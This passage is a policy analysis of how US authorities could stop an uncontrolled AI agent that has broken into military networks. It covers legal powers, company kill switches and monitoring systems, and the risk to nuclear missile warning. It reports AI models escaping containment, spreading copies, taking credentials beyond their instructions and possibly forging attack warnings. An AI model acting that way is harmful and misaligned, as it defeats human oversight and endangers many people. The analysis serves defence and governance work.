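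Any such delegation presumably concerns known Russian hackers, and an ordinary hosting company is a different kind of target. If the Secretary has any doubt about the delegation's scope, he should call the President.

The President should then ask what disabling the server would achieve, since defenders can easily block it. The agent can rent another machine, and the stolen schedules may already be on several. An attack on the server makes most sense if the agent's instructions come from it, or if it holds the only copy of the stolen passwords. The Russians would see an American intrusion and could not tell whether it was the whole operation or preparation for a larger one.

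### A server in Germany

If the machine is in Frankfurt, the German authorities can seize it under their own law and keep the disk intact, which Cyber Command could not do from a distance. PPD-20 normally required the host country's consent, and an unwelcome operation on an ally's soil could itself count as a serious foreign-policy consequence, which required the President's approval.

Asking German officials could cause delays, however, because they may need a court order or it may be the middle of the night in Berlin. Every extra person who knows about the intrusion could also leak it. In 2016 American officials argued over whether to tell host governments when Cyber Command planned to delete Islamic State propaganda from servers in several countries. The State Department, the CIA and the FBI wanted to tell them first.

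After 2018 the State Department was largely unable to inform such countries, according to CyberScoop. Operations abroad often rely on privately owned equipment in third countries, so this secrecy sometimes slowed operations down. The 2022 revision reportedly gave the department more say over notifications, but nobody has said publicly whether that is still the case.

If the server is in Germany, an American official should phone the German government to ask for consent and set a short deadline. If the government refuses or does not answer, and the agent is about to do serious harm, the President should decide whether to act without consent. The Secretary should act alone only if lives depend on it and the President cannot be reached.

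### A server in Ohio

The military mostly cannot act against systems inside the United States. Sections 1642 and 1511 authorise action only in foreign cyberspace. The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it, and searching a private server for evidence looks very much like law enforcement. Courts have allowed actions that mainly serve a military purpose, such as guarding a base. A government lawyer could argue that disabling the server protects NIPRNet in the same way, but the argument is weak while the FBI is available to act.

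PPD-20 let the President approve domestic operations. It also let the Secretary use the emergency exception at home, but only if law enforcement and military support to civilian agencies could not prevent the harm. Presidential approval would satisfy that policy but would not suspend a criminal statute or the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Cyber Command can still help by giving the FBI the server's address and a description of how the agent behaves.

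The FBI can act fastest by asking the hosting company to suspend the customer, which the company can normally do without a court order if the customer has broken its terms of service. Agents would usually need a warrant to read what is on the server, but a federal judge can grant one over the phone. The company may also hand over data without a warrant in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

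If the agent has copied itself to hundreds of American computers, the FBI can't phone every owner. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. In 2021 the FBI got a warrant to delete backdoors from hundreds of computers running Microsoft's Exchange email software, without telling the owners first. In January 2024 it announced that it had removed a Chinese group's malware from hundreds of office and home routers.

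Those operations are the closest models for removing an AI agent from private computers in the United States, but the intruders' software was fairly static. An agent could move while the FBI was still writing its warrant application, so the warrant would have to describe how to recognise a copy instead of listing addresses. Deleting the copies would not repair the flaws that let them in. The rule also allows a search when the computer's location is hidden, so the FBI might discover afterwards that it had searched a computer in another country, such as Germany.

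### Companies working for the government

Since August 2026, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) has also allowed vetted American companies to break into computers abroad on the government's behalf, in operations against foreign criminal groups. One official from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security run the programme and must approve every operation in writing. They can't approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to a use of force. A company must stop if it finds it has hit a computer in the United States by mistake.

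The programme would not apply to an uncontrolled agent, because the agent is not a foreign group. The programme could apply if investigators suspected that foreign criminals had launched the agent, because officials presume that a group is independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. That presumption is risky in the first hours of an intrusion, when a supposed gang may turn out to be an intelligence service. The memorandum also requires checks with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which should catch some of these mistakes.

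Wiley's lawyers say the memorandum does not permit "hack back", in which a victim breaks into an attacker's computers on its own initiative. The two contractors whose logins the agent is using therefore can't break into the server themselves. In military operations, only uniformed personnel may do the hacking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard* (2026) reported in June that the Senate's draft of the next defence act might let contractors do it too.

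### How much to delegate

Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman and co-chair of a commission on cyber policy, opposed the 2022 revision. Lin quotes his warning that pulling back the delegation and adding oversight "in the midst of the execution phase" could undermine national security. James Lewis of the think tank CSIS told CyberScoop that joint operations had suffered because the State Department took so long to agree. Supporters of delegation also pointed to Ukraine, where Cyber Command had moved quickly against Russian hackers.

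The evidence for this argument is hard to check. The praise for the Ukraine operations came from an unnamed source, and in 2020 Langevin was still asking for measures of success beyond the number of operations. But the basic point about speed is sound, and it applies even more strongly to AI agents, which can spread far in the time it takes to hold one meeting.

The State Department and other agencies objected that NSPM-13 put military priorities ahead of diplomacy, human rights and the private companies whose equipment the operations pass through. The Cipher Brief's *Memo to POTUS*, an opinion piece written before the 2018 change, warned of escalation. Officials often assume that an adversary will back down if the United States hits harder, but it may fight back instead. The memo still recommended approving the delegation if it expired after perhaps a year and the Pentagon defined failure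 beforehand.

Lin argues that most cyber operations have small effects and don't need the President's approval, but that those with strategic effects do, and that the policy should make clear which are which. For example, he thinks only the President should approve an operation that could affect an adversary's control of its nuclear weapons. He therefore thinks the usual debate over whether the White House or the Pentagon should approve operations is badly framed.

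His approach suits AI intruders better than a list of enemies does, because officials can often estimate what an operation will break before they know who they are fighting. The President could let the Secretary reversibly disconnect a single server in countries that have agreed to this in advance. The President would still have to approve any operation in a hostile state and any that might disrupt many bystanders. The permission should mention AI agents with no known owner, so that nobody has to stretch an older permission to cover them, and it should expire, like the one in the Cipher Brief's memo.

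The White House needs a way to pause even a good delegation of authority. The memo's example is from 1962, when the US Navy was dropping depth charges to harass nuclear-armed Soviet submarines while President Kennedy was negotiating with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev over missiles in Cuba. Similarly, Cyber Command should not be wiping the server in St Petersburg while the President is asking Moscow to shut it down.

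## Stopping the AI at its source: companies, data centres and emergency powers

An AI agent's model has to run on a computer somewhere. If someone stops the model, the agent can't choose another step, however many networks it has entered. Every copy that relies on the model stops too, so none can react, as an intruder might if its login were cancelled. How quickly someone can stop the model depends on whose computer it runs on.

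### Where the model runs

Many agents use a model that its developer serves over the internet. The program issuing the commands may run on a rented server abroad, but the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on computers run by the developer or a partner cloud company. Such an agent can multiply by opening more sessions, but the developer can end them all by blocking its requests. As long as one company controls access to the model, it can do this even if the model runs in several data centres, as Vox points out that Claude and ChatGPT do, and there is no single machine to unplug.

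If the government hosts the model on its own machines, the developer may be unable to see or stop what the model is doing. The people who run the servers then have to end the agent's job or shut the model down for all its users. In June 2026 the White House ordered a plan for more high-security AI computing facilities, so government hosting will probably become more common.

There is no obvious way to shut down a model once someone has stolen or downloaded its weights. The developer of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used in its investigation, cannot stop other people's copies from running. Officials would have to find each machine running a copy and get its owner to turn it off. The largest models need several expensive chips per copy, so officials could search mostly in data centres, but smaller models can run on hardware that an ordinary office could own.

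In the hypothetical intrusion, calling the AI companies would help investigators tell these cases apart. If a company finds the stolen credentials in its logs, that company can probably stop the agent. If every company searches without finding them, the agent is more likely to be running on copied weights.

### What a company can do voluntarily

A company can suspend a customer's account, stop one of its own computing jobs or withdraw a model from all users. It would rarely have a reason to protect an agent that is stealing military data, so a phone call with some evidence should usually be enough to get it to act.

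OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of models in training, and can warn staff or pause a job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the servers check its permission and reject the request. The stop is not immediate because the servers briefly store earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers reject every request, so disabling it would not let an agent keep running.

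At the busiest pace of the Hugging Face attack, 35 seconds is enough for about three more actions. Deciding to stop the job can take much longer. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June alert, so a faster switch would not have helped. A monitor that can pause a job on its own is more useful here than a faster switch.

Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. Customers' agents run on a separate system with its own shutdown arrangements, and the 35-second figure does not apply to it. Foreign hackers are likely to be customers, as they were in the Claude espionage campaign, so the customer system matters at least as much to the military.

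Stopping the model leaves the agent's scripts running and the stolen passwords on the rented server. An attacker could also program the agent to switch to another company's model if the first stops responding.

OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 20 September an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment. The kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI published its description of Control Room several weeks later.

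### The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models

A company might refuse to act if it doubted the evidence, or if stopping one agent meant taking a product away from millions of people. The President would then need a legal power to compel it. The government first used such a power against an AI model in June 2026, over a disputed security flaw.

In a letter received on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

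Fable was a version of Mythos with safeguards to keep users away from its hacking abilities, and the government had learned of a way round them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Kahn (2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*) reports that some people in the industry saw the order as punishment for the company's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon.

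Commerce acted quickly by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send these letters without consulting the public first, and had often used them to restrict chip sales to China, according to Just Security.

The legal basis for the Commerce Department's order was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied its order to foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether using a model online counts as an export, because the user receives answers but never the weights, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department could reply that a foreign rival can train its own model on the answers. But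 its rule on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exempts finished software, even though experts can sometimes recover the original code from it.

A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds. Commerce first eased the restrictions on Mythos for a list of named organisations, as Tech Policy Press reported, and then lifted them on 30 June. By then Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned that the precedent could affect far more than one or two developers.

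Export controls are an awkward way to stop an intruder, even though this order worked within hours. It applied only to foreigners, and Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A company that checked nationality could have kept serving an American contractor whose agent was inside NIPRNet. If the company had launched the agent itself in a test, there might have been no foreign user to cut off.

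Withdrawing a model also takes it away from defenders. In the hypothetical intrusion, investigators might be using the same model at 8 a.m. to sort through their records. They would do better to have the company suspend the intruder's account and keep the model running.

### Other powers over companies and data centres

No American statute appears to give the President an express power to switch off an AI model. When the White House announced a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models, Just Security argued that making it compulsory would have required an existing statutory power or a new law. Even in an emergency, the President would have to rely on a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

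The speed given for export controls comes from experience, but the other speeds are estimates because no President is known to have used these powers to halt an AI.

| Power | Trigger | Likely speed | Main legal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce decides that an export needs a licence for reasons of national security | Hours | Using a model online may not be an export |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The President declares an emergency over an unusual threat from abroad | Hours, if lawyers have a draft ready | The agent may have no foreign owner |
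| Defense Production Act | The President judges an order necessary or appropriate for national defence | Hours to a day | Congress wrote it to make companies supply things, not to stop them |
| Communications Act, section 706 | The President proclaims a war or threat of war | Hours to proclaim, longer to carry out | A stray agent is not a war, and a data centre may not be a communications facility |

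The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. It would work best against a foreign customer running the agent on an American company's computers. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress barred the President from using the act to restrict "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify.

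Officials might not need a new emergency declaration, because President Trump declared an emergency in 2019 over foreign adversaries exploiting American communications technology. The Harvard Law Review calls that declaration a poor fit because it concerns imports and requires officials to identify the adversary. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives officials very little power to act if an American company's agent exceeds its instructions while running on American machines.

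In February 2026 Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates the act's well-tested powers from its doubtful ones. The government can clearly require a company to fill government orders first for products it already sells. That would help defenders who needed computing power or a model to read their logs, but it would not stop the agent.

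The act also lets the President "allocate" services and facilities on conditions he chooses. He might reserve part of a data centre for the military, leaving the agent without a computer to run on. Presidents have barely used this power since the Korean War, and courts have become sceptical of officials who claim sweeping authority under vague laws. In 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs partly for this reason. When Rozenshtein was writing, the act was due to expire in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* describes plans in October to use it to raise fuel production, so Congress has probably extended it.

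Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the President the most direct power over physical networks. During a war or threat of war, he may close any "facility or station for wire communication" or have the government take it over and compensate the owner. He may do the same to radio transmitters in a lesser national emergency. Congress had telephones and telegraphs in mind when it added wires to the law in 1942. Lawyers could argue that a data centre's cables and switches qualify but its computers do not.

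Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, dismissed the Communications Act as a basis for compulsory reviews of AI models, because courts would probably reject such a stretched reading. Shutting a facility in an emergency is much closer to what Congress intended, but the President would still have to proclaim at least a threat of war, which could alarm a foreign government that had nothing to do with the agent. Shutting a whole data centre would also cut off its other customers, who might include hospitals and the military.

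Legal doubt may not matter much in the first hours. Rozenshtein expects a company facing an order under the Defense Production Act to comply under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and then ask a court to suspend the order. A court can do that within days, but by then the agent would have been off long enough for defenders to clear its footholds. The delay also makes the powers easy to abuse, since an order can hurt a company the President dislikes even if a judge later strikes it down. Before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a law that would let the government block dangerous models but protect companies from political favouritism.

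### Who may switch off the military's own AI

NSPM-11 also restricts the military's AI suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that American personnel depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract terms. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but can grant exceptions for up to a year.

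The rule followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose, and in March 2026 it declared the company a supply-chain risk.

There is a good case for the rule. A supplier that disapproved of a war could switch off the commercial model a missile-defence crew relied on, leaving the crew defenceless. Voters can't remove the supplier's directors, who may also know little about the battle. An enemy who stole access to a remote off switch could also disable the crew's software just before an attack. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues in his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the government is trying to manage its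 dependence on AI infrastructure it does not own.

The same rule could delay stopping the military's own agent if it became the intruder. Suppose a company supplies an agent that defends NIPRNet, and its engineers notice, perhaps before anyone at the base does, that the agent is collecting passwords it was never given. Under the rule, instead of stopping the agent and then phoning the Pentagon, they would first have to find someone who can approve the stop, while the agent keeps spreading.

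The rule would not protect the contractor's personal Claude account or a company's escaped test agent, because the military does not depend on either. But an intruder and a military unit might be using the same model. If the company could stop the intruder only by withdrawing the model from everyone, it would need approval because the unit would lose access too. Companies can avoid this by running the military's copy separately.

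The wording also allows a stricter reading, in which the phrase about approval applies only to modifying a system. A company would then have to give up any means of disabling the system, even one used only at the government's request. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* gives the looser reading, that companies may not disable models without approval. That reading is safer in an intrusion, because agencies could keep the company's off switch as a backup.

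The White House did not name the official who can order an AI system stopped. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. The commander who runs the agent, officials at Fort Meade and the National Manager could each order a stop under their existing powers. But if the model runs in a company's data centre, none of them has access to the machine. They have to call the company, and its engineer on duty needs to know who has the authority to approve a stop.

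The answer may be in the memorandum's classified annex, an updated policy on autonomous weapons due by 3 September 2026, or a joint strategy for managing AI risk due by 3 October. Outsiders have seen none of them.

Agencies could solve much of the problem by approving certain stops in advance. A contract might let the supplier suspend a single agent that uses credentials nobody gave it, provided the supplier calls Fort Meade immediately and the commander can restore the agent. For software that controls weapons or missile defence, the supplier should still have to ask first, because a mistaken shutdown could kill people within minutes.

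### If nobody can find every copy

None of these powers would reach an uncontrolled agent running on copied weights in many countries. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examined three drastic measures that one country could in principle take alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. The measures were a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI programs deployed against the rogue one.

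None of the three options is reliable, according to the summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). All carry large uncertainties, severe side effects and serious practical barriers. Vermeer told Vox that people suggest such "wild options" as if they were viable.

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth can produce a pulse that damages electronics and power grids across a wide area. People there could lose electricity, running water and hospital care, while protected machines and those farther away kept working. Another nuclear power might also mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

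The internet has no central switch, so shutting it down would require thousands of separately run networks to act together. Payments and supply chains would fail, and officials would lose many of the channels they need to coordinate a response. Copies of the AI could keep running on machines that stayed on, and spread again once connections returned.

Specialised AI programs sent to hunt the rogue AI would do less physical damage, but they would have to enter people's computers without their consent. They might also fail against a more capable AI or get out of control themselves.

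An agent copying flight schedules would not come close to justifying any of these measures. Officials would do better to work through the data centres one at a time.

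## When the intrusion reaches nuclear command or missile warning

Suppose that on the second night defenders find the agent from the hypothetical intrusion on a computer that processes missile warnings. Even if nobody has seen it do any harm there, the crisis is far more dangerous than when the agent was in the flight-scheduling system, because airmen can schedule flights on paper for a day but can't detect missiles without computers. Only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. He might have a few minutes to decide, and most of his information would have come through computers that the agent may have altered.

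### The President's authority and the systems that serve it

The President needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear strike. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), he can ask senior officers for advice, but neither they nor Congress can overrule him. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would help authenticate the order and make sure the President understood its implications. Officers need not obey an illegal order, but doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

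This power rests largely on tradition. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces its first written form to a 1948 National Security Council paper, which left the decision to the Chief Executive "when he considers such decision to be required".

If the warning systems indicated an attack, the President would join an emergency conference with the Secretary, the Chairman and other military leaders, who would describe the attack and his options. An aide who is always near him carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds war plans. To give an order, the President would identify himself with codes from a card he carries. Strategic Command, which commands the nuclear forces, would then carry out the order.

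Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that a President who wanted to launch before they landed would have less than 10 minutes to take in the warning and decide. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system for ordering a launch was "designed for speed and decisiveness".

Shanahan (2025), a retired general who ran the Pentagon's centre for AI, explains two terms from military doctrine in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of presidential authority over nuclear operations. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the means of exercising that authority, including the buildings, equipment, communications, procedures and people. Outside the military, "nuclear command and control" usually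 covers both. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a great many ordinary networks and sensors feed information into them.

Breaking into a computer wouldn't give an agent the President's authority. To launch a weapon, it would have to produce a valid order and get crews to act on it, and the nuclear codes exist partly to prevent that. But it could do terrible harm without launching anything. It might show nonexistent missiles on a warning screen, hide real ones, or cut the links between the President and his forces. It might even do such harm without entering a nuclear system, by altering the intelligence reports that the President's advisers read.

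Outsiders can't judge how exposed nuclear command and missile warning systems are. The Pentagon admitted in 2018 that cyber weapons had created "new challenges and potential vulnerabilities" for them, in a passage quoted in *DOD's nuclear posture review includes tougher cyber defenses* (Liang, 2018). The military is now modernising them. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early warning is already semi-automated and that AI could change how staff process, verify and present the information. Better software might catch errors that people miss, but it would also add another layer between the sensors and the President that an intruder could corrupt.

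### When a cyberattack could bring a nuclear response

Nuclear "declaratory policy" is what a government announces about when it might use nuclear weapons. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) reserved them for "extreme circumstances", which it said could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on civilians or infrastructure and attacks on nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". The passage neither mentions hacking nor limits the means of attack, so a cyberattack that disabled missile warning could qualify.

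Pentagon officials presented the new wording as a clarification of old policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, called it unprecedented, because the 2010 review had also referred to extreme circumstances but counted fewer things as extreme. When a reporter asked what kind of non-nuclear attack, such as a massive cyberattack, would qualify, the Pentagon's policy chief declined to discuss hypothetical cases, according to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018). The vagueness was deliberate, since the new review defends keeping "some ambiguity" about what would trigger a nuclear response.

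The Biden administration dropped the list of examples in its 2022 review. It called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of nuclear weapons, but it also wanted them to deter a narrow range of other attacks with strategic effects. It did not say whether tampering with missile warning was one of those attacks.

The current administration has not published a review of its own. *Pentagon plots new nuclear options for Trump* (Phillips, 2026) cites an NBC report that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, was leading work on a classified strategy with more options for using tactical nuclear weapons in a regional war with Russia or China. The Pentagon was still reviewing its strategy in early October, according to *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Nothing public from that work appears to settle how the United States would treat an attack on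 its warning systems.

Read literally, the 2018 wording covers an uncontrolled agent, because it describes the target of an attack and not the attacker, but the reasoning behind it does not apply to such an agent. Deterrence means persuading attackers that they will lose more than they gain, and the Pentagon addressed its warning to "potential adversaries" whom it could identify and hold accountable. An agent that nobody directs has no territory to lose, and its copies may be running in a dozen countries, some of them allies. A nuclear strike on the data centre in Frankfurt would kill a great many Germans and probably leave the agent running elsewhere. It would also be very hard to justify under the law of armed conflict, which requires an attack to be necessary, proportionate and aimed at a military target.

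The policy is most dangerous while officials still suspect a state. A country planning a nuclear first strike might well begin by disabling American warning systems, so an agent found in those systems looks like the start of a war. In the invented briefing, there is only a 40 per cent chance that a foreign state is behind the agent. A President who made a nuclear threat on that basis would more likely than not be threatening a government that had done nothing, and that government might then prepare for an American attack.

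But if the United States publicly promised never to treat a stray AI agent as a strategic attack, a hostile state could send an agent into the warning network and then disown it. The President could instead leave the public threat as vague as it is and privately tell his advisers that an intrusion of doubtful origin, with no other sign of attack, does not justify using nuclear weapons.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

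Several times between November 1979 and June 1980, American computers falsely showed Soviet missile attacks. Nobody had broken in, but staff had to decide whether the missiles on their screens were real, as they would if an intruder had put them there.

On 9 November 1979 NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, was testing new warning software inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. According to the U.S. Space Force, it planned to simulate a third world war on an off-line backup system. The simulated attack somehow appeared on the live display, and the system automatically sent it to other command centres, including those at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

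The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, describes the reaction. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which a President would direct a nuclear war took off without the President on board. Officers convened a "threat assessment conference", one level below the conference that would have included the President. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown later assured President Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. His memo is in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown.

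Officers found the error by comparing the display with the sensors. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some of the sensor data directly, and within a minute their staff saw that it did not match the display. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected nothing. Brown wrote that the conference rejected the warning in less than six minutes. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". That is hard to reconcile with Brown's account, which he wrote to reassure the President.

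Nobody ever established the cause of the failure, though newspapers blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), the general in command of NORAD, reported after four months of tests that his staff could not reproduce it. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not got the money.

The next serious alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. The command's staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. The screen cleared and the crews shut the engines down. Then land-based missiles appeared on the same screen, and later the Pentagon's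 screen showed an attack from submarines. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed the night for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

Officers at every command post soon concluded that the data was false because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference itself set off preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming.

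Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was changing some of those zeros to twos, and NORAD's staff had no display showing what they were sending. On 6 June, while they were trying to reproduce the error, it happened again. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, records that some bomber crews started their engines a second time.

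In a famous story about these alarms, a 3 a.m. call about incoming missiles woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. He was a minute from phoning the President when he learned in another call that the other warning systems showed nothing. Robert Gates told the story in his memoirs. The National Security Archive linked it to November 1979, but the hour fits the June alarm better. If the story is accurate, the warning came closer to reaching Carter than the official accounts suggest.

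Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind. An unnamed official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

NORAD changed the test message, added a display of outgoing warnings and built a separate test centre. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that false events continued after NORAD's repairs.

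A capable AI agent would be much harder to catch than the chip. It could copy the pattern of a real attack, perhaps from the military's own exercise files, and show every command post the same picture. That would remove two of the three clues that exposed the false alarm in June 1980, leaving only the sensors. Hart and Goldwater raised a related concern at the time, asking whether the staff could have handled a real attack if somebody had first introduced "stray and erroneous data" into the system. If an agent raised three false alarms in one night, tired officers might dismiss a fourth warning even if it was real.

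### How much to trust a warning from a compromised system

The value of a warning depends on how often the system gives false ones. The figures in this example are invented. On a given night in a tense period, the chance of a real missile attack is 1 in 10,000, and a real attack triggers the warning 99 per cent of the time. When there is no attack, a sound system gives a false warning on 1 night in 100,000, and a compromised system gives one on 1 night in 100.

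The arithmetic is easiest to follow over ten million such nights.

| | Sound system | Compromised system |
|---|---|---|
| Nights with a real attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real attacks that trigger the warning | 990 | 990 |
| Nights without an attack | 9,999,000 | 9,999,000 |
| False warnings | about 100 | 99,990 |
| Chance that a warning is true | 990 ÷ 1,090, or about 91% | 990 ÷ 100,980, or about 1% |

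If missiles appear on the warning screen and nobody has told the President about the intruder, he will believe that an attack is about 91 per cent likely when the right figure is 1 per cent. Whoever briefs him on a warning should therefore say first whether anyone suspects that the warning network has been broken into. General Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, needs to be on the emergency conference call if his staff have found an agent in a warning system. The Congressional Research Service's list of participants does not name his post, although "other military leaders" could include him.

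An independent sensor restores most of commanders' lost ability to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Suppose a radar is as reliable as an uncompromised warning system and reports over its own line, which the agent can't reach. If the radar also shows missiles, the chance of a real attack rises from 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent. If it shows nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000, the same as before the warning. But if the radar's data passes through the compromised network, the agent can forge both reports, and the second adds little or nothing to the first.

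In 1980 the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles fed all four main command posts directly, while data from the other sensors reached the other three posts only through NORAD. Hart and Goldwater considered it critical that the satellites detected heat and the radars tracked objects, because something that fooled one was unlikely to fool the other. There is no public information on how separate today's feeds are. Moving them onto a common network, or merging them with a single piece of software, would let an intruder falsify everything from one place. Checking the satellites against the radars also takes time, because the radars detect land-based missiles several minutes later.

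A hawkish adviser would immediately raise a possibility that the example leaves out, which is that an intruder in the warning network may itself be a sign of a coming attack. If the President decides that finding the intruder raises the chance of an attack that night from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a warning from the compromised system is 50 per cent likely to be true. A separate radar that showed nothing would bring this back down to about 1 per cent. The independent sensor is therefore even more valuable to a President who thinks the intrusion may signal an attack.

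A compromised system can also miss an attack. If the agent hid half of all real attacks, the chance that one was under way on a night without any warning would still be small, but it would rise about fiftyfold, from about 1 in a million to 1 in 20,000.

The warning computers produced at least four false alerts between January 1979 and June 1980, counting a minor one on 28 May, or about one every 137 nights. That rate is much closer to the example's compromised system than to its sound one, which suggests that the figure for the sound system is too optimistic. The staff coped because they did not rely on a single display.

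If the President doubts a warning, he can wait, because missiles on submarines would probably survive a first strike and bombers can take off without being sent to attack. If he waits and the warning is true, the United States might lose its land-based missiles and some command posts, but launching on a false warning would start a nuclear war. Waiting is clearly better if there is a 1 per cent chance that the warning is true, and probably better even if the chance is 50 per cent.

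Some analysts want to give up the option of launching before enemy missiles land, because of the false alarms of the Cold War. Others say the option helps deter an attack, and that no President would treat ambiguous data as proof of an all-out strike. They may be right about ambiguous data, but an AI agent that had studied the warning system would try to make its false data look clear.

### Promises to keep people in nuclear decisions

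In November 2024 President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Shanahan welcomes the agreement but stresses that it is not binding. He thinks it also draws attention away from the subtler risk that AI elsewhere in the military will give leaders false confidence in what they think they know.

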